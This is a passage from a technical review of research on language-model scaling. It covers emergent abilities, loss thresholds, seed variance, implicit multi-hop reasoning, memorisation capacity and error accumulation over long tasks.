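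To check whether the scoring rule was responsible, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option on MMLU and C-Eval. It stayed flat and began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain that this was not progress on the task. The score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. A model that is only guessing among four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 if it gives each a probability of 0.25, and 1.5 on average if it puts all its probability on one at random. It can therefore halve its score just by spreading its probability more evenly. The measured score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had fallen below the threshold.

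This is good evidence that the scoring rule can't explain the late rise on the two examinations. The evidence is weaker for multi-step arithmetic, because Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by whether the final answer was right and so could have missed gradual progress in the steps.

It is also unclear why four such different tests share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are harder than the other eight. Having to learn to reply with a letter can't fully explain the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

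A much simpler experiment gives some support to the agreement between model sizes. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models learned to resume a sequence that had appeared earlier in their input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly made the jump at about the same loss. In one version of the task, the smallest model made the jump at a somewhat higher loss than the others.

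Because loss depends on the training text and the tokens, the figure of 2.2 does not carry over to another developer's models.

### The same training with a different random start

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, but training involves chance. A random seed sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model with different seeds and found that some jumps depend on the seed.

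In the main experiment, 200 small Transformers of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not, with few in between. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of models that succeeded and the average accuracy changed much more gradually.

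Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 34 percent chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes. That result looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of learning the skill rises steadily. In the other cases, the jump appears elsewhere or the skill seems to come and go as size increases.

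Zhao and colleagues did find something like a true threshold, but at a smaller model size than a single series of models would suggest. No model could add the longer numbers until it had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer (the parts of a layer that each select earlier tokens to draw on). At that point, a group of copies suddenly appeared that could do it, though most still failed.

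The results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously. Exact-match scoring therefore did not create the split. Losses on the training text formed only one group, so an ordinary loss curve would not reveal that copies of the same model differed so much in ability.

The researchers could not afford to train large language models from scratch dozens of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 80 random seeds and 10 percent MMLU data, the smaller model's scores split into one group near 0 percent and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. All copies of the larger model scored around that level or better.

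We can learn little about reasoning from this experiment. A score near 0 on a four-option test is much worse than guessing, and means the model was not replying with a valid option. The lucky copies had mostly learned to answer in the right format. The copies also shared most of their earlier training, so fully independent models might vary more or less than these did.

In a test of English grammar, larger models followed a rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct rule. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then used new sentences to find out which rule each model had learned. Three-layer models averaged about 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they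 consistently followed the wrong rule.

### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside a model that makes a skill appear. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions trained from different seeds, with copies saved throughout training.

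In one task, the model was given a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Other tasks were completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and inferring that John is giving something to Mary in a sentence that mentions both. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten versions at each size did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

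The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Because the measure was the probability of a single token, neither all-or-nothing scoring nor multiplying probabilities across several tokens (pⁿ) can explain the jump.

Some of the model's attention heads also changed when the probability rose. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another attended to the matching place in the first string. The model could copy correctly only with both heads.

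To test whether these patterns caused the success, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the first saved copy that succeeded into the last one that failed, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns in the 16 most influential heads closed most of the gap in probability between the two copies. The rest of the earlier copy was nearly ready to do the task but lacked the right attention patterns.

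The experiment makes a skill appear only one saved copy earlier, which is at most 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. It doesn't show that one could insert a skill into a model much earlier in training.

Baherwani and colleagues then trained small models on artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern was known. In one, each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits, and the model had to discover which three. The model improved in sudden jumps as its attention heads found the right bits. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the correct pattern, the models learned almost at once. In another task, each output depended only on a few neighbouring cells, but making the sequence longer made those cells much harder to find. With 512 cells in each row, models learned quickly with the nudge but made no progress in 10,000 training steps without it. More attention heads helped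 on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This could be one reason larger models acquire such skills earlier.

Theoretical work suggests that attention can produce such jumps by itself. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses a small model that learns to copy tokens, and finds that the model's loss drops discontinuously once the amount of training data reaches a critical level. The change is more gradual with a simplified form of attention. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) connects similar changes in BERT, an older language model, to a critical amount of data, and notes that results vary more between random seeds near the point where the new pattern appears.

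This is strong evidence that abrupt learning happens, but the skills are elementary and the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters. Solving a word problem probably draws on many such skills. Even within the copying task, the jumps came at different times for different strings, so the average score over many strings would rise more gradually than the score on any one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, cautions that changes inside a model and changes in its behaviour need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

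### How many jumps add up to a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how the loss can fall smoothly even if models learn skills abruptly. They suppose that predicting text requires very many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the kth quantum is needed for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

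Suppose each token needs exactly one quantum, and its loss is b if the model lacks that quantum and a if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens whose quantum is missing)

The missing share is the sum of the frequencies from quantum n + 1 onwards, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss above the floor a falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent α.

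The table works this out for α = 1, where the frequencies are proportional to 1/k².

| Quanta learned | Tokens whose quantum is missing | Tokens improved by the next quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

Each new quantum lowers the loss on its own tokens from b to a in a single jump. But by the time a model has 100 quanta, the next jump affects only six tokens in 100,000, too few to notice in the average loss. Real language models have a much smaller exponent than this example, so their loss falls far more slowly.

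Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each one, a network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, which the researchers had built in.

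For language, the evidence is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that the latter tokens depend on many quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

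The quantization model also helps connect the other findings. If models learn skills in a fixed order, a model's loss indicates which skills it has learned, whatever its size. This would explain why models of different sizes in the study by Du and colleagues began to succeed at the same loss. If chance sometimes changes the order, two copies of a model with nearly equal losses can differ on a particular skill, as Zhao and colleagues found. Numbered lists, one of the skills that Baherwani and colleagues saw appear abruptly, came from Michaud and colleagues' list of likely quanta.

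Ability can also jump late when a test question needs several quanta, because the model may fail until it has learned the rarest of them. The average loss does not show which quanta a reasoning problem needs or how rare they are.

### Forecasting a jump before it happens

It is easier to show afterwards that progress was smooth than to predict a jump. Wei and colleagues looked at the loss on the correct answers for six of their emergent tasks. The loss was already improving in models that still scored at chance, so the small models were making progress that their scores didn't show. But this didn't let the researchers predict the model size at which scores would rise.

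Someone could in principle have forecast accuracy on addition by measuring how often small models got single digits right, extending that curve to a larger model and raising the result to the power of the number of digits in the answer. The last step magnifies small errors. If the forecast accuracy per digit is 0.90 and the true value is 0.93, the forecast for a five-digit answer is 59 percent and the true accuracy is 70 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues did not make this kind of forecast. They correctly predicted what rescoring and extra test questions would reveal, but the larger models already existed and their jumps were well known. Computer scientist Tianshi Li raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine, saying that the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can say in advance which measures will jump and when.

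Some researchers have chosen a smooth measure in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding score and van Adrichem and colleagues did with their hints. Jumps caused by scoring are therefore sometimes predictable in practice, if researchers know how to divide the task into parts or make it gradually easier.

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. A coach can forecast success by measuring jump height. But the post argues that for many reasoning tasks, nobody knows what corresponds to jump height until a model has solved the task. It also notes that a long written solution can fail at any step, so the chance of getting it right is the product of the chances of getting each step right, as with the digits of a sum.

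When models learn a skill abruptly, a single model may show no gradual improvement to measure. Forecasters could instead train many copies of a model from different random seeds and estimate the chance that a model of that size learns the skill. This is practical only for small models, and rare successes are easy to miss. If 5 percent of copies would succeed, a researcher who trains 20 has a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes. Results vary more between seeds near a transition, which might serve as an early warning, but nobody has shown that this works for reasoning in large models.

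A loss threshold is easier to use once someone has found it. If the loss falls with model size N as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the irreducible loss, then an ability with threshold η should appear at

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

Researchers can locate the threshold only from a model that has already crossed it, so the method can predict when other models trained on the same data will gain that ability, but not that a new ability is coming. Du and colleagues say that larger models are not guaranteed to have further thresholds. Uncertainty about the threshold also makes the predicted model size very uncertain. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 12 times the compute, so an error of 0.1 in the threshold could put the compute forecast off by a factor of about 12.

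All of these methods also need a test for the ability. BIG-Bench contained dozens of tasks on which no GPT-3 or PaLM model beat chance, so researchers could watch for improvement on them. Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not train models specifically for such tasks and probably don't know everything a model can do. A larger model may therefore gain an ability that nobody was measuring in the smaller ones.

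## Reasoning without written steps

A model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. If it answers immediately, it has to find and combine the facts within its layers, which researchers call implicit or latent reasoning. Scores on immediate answers are the most direct check on whether reasoning follows the perplexity curve, because they don't depend on how well a model writes out a solution.

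In the cleanest comparison available, Allen-Zhu's plain Transformers improve steadily in perplexity and MMLU accuracy as they grow from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, but their reasoning without written steps does not improve steadily. On the two-hop questions about birth years, only the largest model beats chance, scoring about 50 percent where guessing would score 33.3 percent.

### Lower perplexity without better two-hop answers

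To answer, a model has to follow a link from one person to another born in the same year. The prompts contain no solved examples and end with an unfinished sentence, such as "Paul Adeyemi was born in the year of". Each model answered 1,000 prompts, so luck typically moves a score by about 1.5 points. The gain at 8 billion parameters is therefore real, but small. A model that followed the link on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 25 + 75/3, or 50 percent.

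Allen-Zhu also trained linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. Some models of each design have Canon layers, small additions that mix each token's representation with those of the previous three tokens. The table compares four 8-billion-parameter models, of which GLA5 and GDN2 are linear.

| Model | Perplexity | MMLU | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.60 | 60.6% | about 50% |
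| Transformer with Canon | 9.19 | 62.4% | about 50% |
| GLA5 with Canon | 9.22 | 63.0% | within 5 points of chance |
| GDN2 with Canon | 9.20 | 64.0% | within 5 points of chance |

Both linear models predict Wikipedia text better than the plain Transformer and score higher on MMLU, but they do worse on the two-hop questions. They can recall a stated birth year almost perfectly when no other text intervenes, so they lack the ability to follow the link between facts. Perplexity and MMLU scores therefore don't show which models have begun to combine facts, even among models of the same size trained on the same text.

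Two-hop accuracy also stayed near chance when Allen-Zhu tested cities, colleges and full birth dates instead of birth years, and tried other wordings and answer formats. Hybrid models that combine attention with linear layers did not become reliable either.

Allen-Zhu attributes this to the training data. Filtered and rewritten web text teaches a model many facts but apparently does little to teach it how to link them. Developers usually save explicit reasoning examples for later stages of training, when the model's internal representations have already formed around recalling facts. In earlier experiments, a model trained only on error-free mathematics solutions could learn to correct errors afterwards only if the extra training lasted about as long as the original training. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the training text well before the model has trained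 on a trillion tokens.

Results from small models support this explanation. Transformers with Canon layers and fewer than 100 million parameters were trained on examples of an artificial task that requires following several links, and they quickly learned to do it almost perfectly. A network can therefore learn to follow links at about one eightieth of the size at which models trained on web text first showed any sign of doing so. But Allen-Zhu did not train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same web text with two-hop examples added, so nobody knows how many examples such a model would need.

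### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Much larger models can connect facts stated in a prompt without writing out the steps. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with written reasoning switched off. Their questions link chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, as in "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" In one version, the prompt states the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar decoy chains. In another, the model has to rely on memory, and the researchers used only chains in which it could recall each fact separately.

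The detailed results cover three models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When the prompt included the facts, all three answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions correctly. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered only 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions and at most 12 percent of four-hop questions.

We can't tell how much of the improvement over Allen-Zhu's models comes from size, because the larger models also had more training and different data.

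Accuracy falls on longer chains for these models too. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy was 99 percent at three hops, 81 at four, 58 at five and 29 at six. Each extra hop multiplied accuracy by a smaller factor (0.82, then 0.72, then 0.50), whereas the factor would stay constant if every hop carried the same risk of error. One possible reason is that a model has a fixed number of layers, and longer chains need more than it has.

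Models can fail at even two hops when the text gives fewer cues. Detkov and colleagues also tested models on random networks of 50 to 60 nodes, listing the connections as pairs of two-letter labels. The same three models could name a node one step from a given node 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Roughly one node in seven is two steps away in such networks, so the worst of those scores is no better than chance. The other 12 models followed the same pattern, so the drop persisted across a more than thousandfold range of model sizes.

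### Why two known facts fail to combine

The gap between prompt and memory suggests that how a model stores facts matters. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom has a friend and an enemy. The training text linked facts about one group of people, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend, but stated facts about a second group only one at a time.

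For the second group, models learned the single facts and could not combine them at any size tested.

| Parameters | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

For the first group, the smallest model's two-hop accuracy reached 76 percent with the best mixture of training text. Examples helped when they left the friend unnamed, as the test questions do, but examples that named the friend did not help on their own. This may not be reasoning, because a model that has read the birthday of Zinedine's friend can store it as one more fact about Zinedine. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the models learned associations with particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1 percent throughout.

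*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* studies the problem in a small, eight-layer Transformer. The researchers trained it on many single facts and on two-hop combinations of some of them. The model could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step of some training example. It failed if that fact had appeared in training only on its own, even though the model could recall the fact perfectly.

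The order of the layers explains this. Suppose the question is who Bob's mother's boss is, and Bob's mother is Alice. By about the fifth layer, the model represents Alice internally, and the remaining layers have to look up her boss. But when the model learned the single fact about Alice's boss, it read the name "Alice" in the text and found the answer in its lower layers. The upper layers only had to turn that answer into a word, so they never learned to look up Alice's boss themselves.

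A larger, real model shows a similar pattern. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examines 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B can recall. For 78 percent of the works, the author was among the ten words that the model's internal state most favoured at the end of "[title] was written by". At the matching point in "The person who wrote [title] died in", this was true of at most 0.1 percent of the works in every layer checked. Replacing the internal state there with the one the model has when it reads the author's name raised two-hop accuracy from 27 to 39 percent. Most answers were still wrong, so the missing author explains only some of the errors.

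They could also repair a fact by changing how the model stores it, but this did little for other facts. After they rewrote 120 facts of one kind, accuracy on questions involving other facts of that kind was 56 percent, compared with 54. This makes it hard to see how a model could learn the skill once and apply it to everything it knows.

Exposure may also explain why real facts combine more easily than invented ones. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in later training, but could combine an invented fact with a real one learned earlier. The real fact had probably appeared in many contexts, some of which required the model to use it as an intermediate step.

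If the layers are the problem, one remedy is to run the question through them twice, so that the layers that looked up the first fact can also look up the second. This worked in the experiments in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, including on second facts the model had seen only on their own. But it may not work under ordinary training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies usually train a model only on the answers, whereas language models learn to predict every token.

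Zhang and Chen built looped models that pass the middle name to the second round as if it were an input word. When trained only on answers, two of the three versions were almost perfect on questions whose middle name had never appeared in a two-hop example. When the models were trained to predict every token, accuracy on those questions rose and then fell. The models could still recall both facts, but they got worse at the second step. Ordinary next-token training can therefore produce a reasoning skill and later weaken it.

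### Layers and practice

Adding parameters helps more in some parts of a network than in others. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes models that had to draw logical conclusions in up to 12 steps, with and without writing the steps down. Starting from an eight-layer model, the researchers added either attention heads or layers, keeping the total number of parameters roughly comparable. Adding layers could close the gap between answering immediately and writing out the steps, but adding heads did not. A scaling law based only on parameter count does not capture this difference.

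Larger models do better when they get enough practice on one task. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), models learned to search a network for a route, starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones. The measure is lookahead, the number of steps ahead a model must search to make its next move correctly. Earlier work had found that larger models were no better at this, but they did better with gradual training. The limits below come from curves fitted to each model's progress.

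| Model | Parameters | Estimated limit of lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 51 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 82 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 235 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 324 |

A smaller Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, did not get past a lookahead of 9. The limit's rise with size is far from a clean power law. More than tripling the parameters from 410 million raises the limit by 61 percent, and then doubling them nearly triples it. The limits are also extrapolations, since the largest Pythia model had reached a lookahead of only 133. Qwen3 has the highest limit with less than a quarter as many parameters as the largest Pythia model, so its design or earlier training must have mattered more than its size.

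### The smallest model that reasons as well as any

Most scaling studies measure how much better larger models get. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead investigated how small a model can be before its reasoning suffers. They trained models on knowledge graphs, which are collections of three-part facts such as "DC, is the capital of, USA". The models then had to fill in missing facts that follow from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, A must be C's grandfather. The models weren't given these rules, so they had to infer them from patterns in the facts.

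Each test question had ten options, so guessing scores 10 percent. The first experiments used a real knowledge graph, FB15K-237, with 14,505 entities (people, places and other things) and about 310,000 facts. Larger models fitted the training facts better, but after long training, loss on the missing facts fell at first as model size increased, then rose for the largest models.

The larger models were overfitting, learning the particular training facts at the expense of the patterns. Each training step used 1,024 facts, so 10,000 steps on a graph of this size amount to about 33 passes through it. The scaling laws for loss apply to text that is not repeated, so they don't cover this case. A large model could still do well if the researchers stopped its training early enough. The U-shape shows a risk of long training on limited data, and it doesn't mean that large models reason worse.

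Because stopping early matters, Wang and colleagues compared models by the lowest test loss each one reached at any point in training. They define the optimal size as the smallest number of parameters that satisfies

lowest loss at this size ≤ lowest loss at any size + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. With longer training, this optimal size settled at a stable value. It is not the size at which a model reasons perfectly. If the facts leave the answers ambiguous, even the best model will often be wrong, and a small model may be enough to match it.

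To predict the optimal size, the researchers measured how hard a graph is to search. They imagined someone walking from entity to entity at random, and calculated how unpredictable the walk is. Their measure, graph search entropy, is

H = E × (log₂ λ + R)

where E is the number of entities, log₂ λ is the average uncertainty in bits about which entity comes next, and R is the uncertainty about which relation leads there. (λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of connections. If every entity has the same number of outgoing links, λ is simply that number.)

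Across many artificial graphs, the optimal size rose roughly linearly with this entropy, at about 124 parameters per bit (0.008 bits per parameter). The linear fit explained 85 percent of the variation, and its prediction for FB15K-237 was close to the observed size. The optimal size increased with the number of entities, facts and kinds of relation, but the number of rules barely affected it.

Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, each with 32 outgoing links spread evenly over 8 kinds of relation. Then λ is 32, log₂ λ is 5, and R is log₂ 8, or 3. The entropy is 10,000 × (5 + 3), or 80,000 bits. At 124 parameters per bit, that requires a model with about 9.9 million parameters.

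The artificial setting limits how far these numbers generalize. The line comes from models trained on random numbers in place of names, so they could not use similarities of meaning. A model trained on ordinary text can learn that "Paris" and "Lyon" have much in common and apply what it learns about one to the other. Wang and colleagues expect models trained on natural language to need at most the size their theory predicts. When they wrote the FB15K-237 facts as English sentences, the trends were similar but noisier. Nobody has calculated the graph search entropy of a full pretraining corpus, so the law can't yet predict how large a general model should be.

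### Remembering compared with reasoning

Researchers have measured a much higher capacity for memorised facts. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts whose information content they could calculate. For example, a birth year chosen at random from 60 equally likely years carries log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, of facts.

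According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), a model must see each fact 1,000 times to reach that capacity of 2 bits per parameter, and 100 exposures give only 1 bit per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures capacity differently, by training models on unrelated items that they can only memorise and enlarging the dataset until the total amount memorised stops rising. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the result as about 3.6 bits per parameter.

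A language model's storage capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters, which makes it one of the more predictable benefits of size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

Wang and colleagues caution that the figures of 2 and 0.008 bits per parameter measure different kinds of information, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as remembering. For the invented graph above, the ratio is about five. The graph has 320,000 links, and recording where each one leads means choosing among 10,000 entities, which takes about 13.3 bits. The links therefore contain about 4.3 million bits, although the graph search entropy is only 80,000. Storing the links at 2 bits per parameter would take about 2.1 million parameters,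 compared with the 9.9 million needed for reasoning.

The invented graph is unusually regular, so the factor of five is only illustrative. But it suggests that a model that reasons over stored facts uses a fairly large share of its parameters to store them.

### Parameters for knowledge, data for code

If remembering and reasoning use parameters differently, the best model size for a given compute budget should depend on which one a developer wants. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the size with the lowest loss on the correct answers, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for general text. The tests were either factual questions or coding tasks, with coding standing in for reasoning.

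The best balance for factual questions was a larger model trained on fewer tokens than is usual for general text, while for code it was a smaller model trained on more. The researchers noticed this pattern on one set of tests and confirmed it on others they had set aside.

The training text could have caused this difference, since about 58 percent of it was rich in facts and only 20 percent was code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the shares at the smallest compute budget. Adding more code raised the best model size for code, and adding more factual text did the same for knowledge. With equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A few rules can generate many lines of code, but unrelated facts, such as two people's birthdays, cannot be derived from each other.

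These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning requires many parameters. A coding problem usually puts much of the necessary information in the prompt, while a knowledge graph model has to store all of its facts in its parameters. The best model size probably depends more on how much the model has to remember for a task than on whether the task involves reasoning.

Code is also an imperfect substitute for reasoning. Completing a program can depend on remembering the names of library functions, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a reference solution, not whether it could write a working program. Their comparison of equal shares covers only the smallest compute budget. At that budget, changing the validation text, which developers use to measure loss, moved the apparent best model size by more than 30 percent, and the effect still exceeded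 10 percent at the three largest budgets. A developer can fit a loss curve well and still choose a poor model size for reasoning if the validation text contains too little reasoning.

### Progress across released models

Controlled experiments mostly use small models, so they can miss improvements in frontier models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests commercial models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The model must reply with only the answer. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5 percent.

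Some of the tests inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler between the question and the answer. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model extra tokens to compute over.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
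| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The improvement since GPT-4 is large and proved at least one forecast wrong. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and proposed two test questions for 2026. The easier question was the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80 percent of the time, but Opus 4.5 never did.

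Models found it easier to add separately recalled facts than to chain them. On a larger set of addition questions, Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent. A model can look up both numbers in the same layers and add them afterwards, but in a chain it must finish the first lookup before it can begin the second. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Both results fit the idea that the number of layers limits implicit reasoning.

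These scores don't form a scaling curve, because the developers have not published the models' sizes and the models also differ in training data and methods. Opus 4 did better on the chained questions than the later Opus 4.5, so progress was also uneven. The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a set meant to contain better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53.

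The Gemini scores may also be inflated, because users can't turn off that model's written reasoning. The test counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but hidden reasoning could have gone undetected. The post gives a little under a 10 percent chance that this greatly inflated the scores. Near-chance results on four-hop questions make it less likely, since a model writing out hidden steps should have solved many of those too. When Opus 4.5 was allowed to write out its reasoning, it answered 96.8 percent of the questions correctly.

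## Reasoning over many written steps

Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on chained questions when it could write out its reasoning, because each written step becomes part of the input for the next one. This means the number of layers no longer limits how many steps a model can take. But a model can make a mistake at any step, so the length of task it can finish depends on its error rate per step.

### From step accuracy to task length

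As with the tokens of an exact answer, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps with probability p^H, if its errors are independent and it never corrects one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this rule to work out how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy (p) | Steps with 50% success | Steps with 80% success |
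|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

For a model that rarely makes errors, the task length it can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. They cite a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Starting from a step accuracy of 90 percent, three such doublings would require gains of only 4.9, 2.5 and 1.3 percentage points.

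The gains needed in step accuracy get smaller, but not necessarily easier to achieve. If the step error rate falls as a power law in model size, with exponent α, task length grows roughly as size to the power α, which is slow when α is small. The formula turns a forecast of step accuracy into a forecast of task length, but researchers still have to measure how step accuracy changes with model size and check that it stays constant during a task.

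### What a model's own mistakes do

Sinha and colleagues tested the second point with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, they gave the model one of the words, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the result. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

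All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of 95.5 percent per turn would give about the same chance, and Qwen3's accuracy on the first turn was well above that. Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number, whether or not the earlier total was right.

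To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so long inputs alone do some harm. This drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on the next turn, and increasing model size did not eliminate this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. It may occur because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes.

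Self-conditioning, in which one error makes the next more likely, breaks the assumption that errors are independent. But it can't make a model's first mistake come sooner, because until then the history contains no errors. The length of a flawless run therefore depends on accuracy when the history has no errors, which does improve with model size. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model could recover from a mistake. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents.

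Reasoning models, which are further trained to write long chains of thought, did not show the effect. When Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them favor correct answers over likely continuations. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since their earlier thinking was no longer in the input and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that did not write out their thinking, which gives the second explanation some support.

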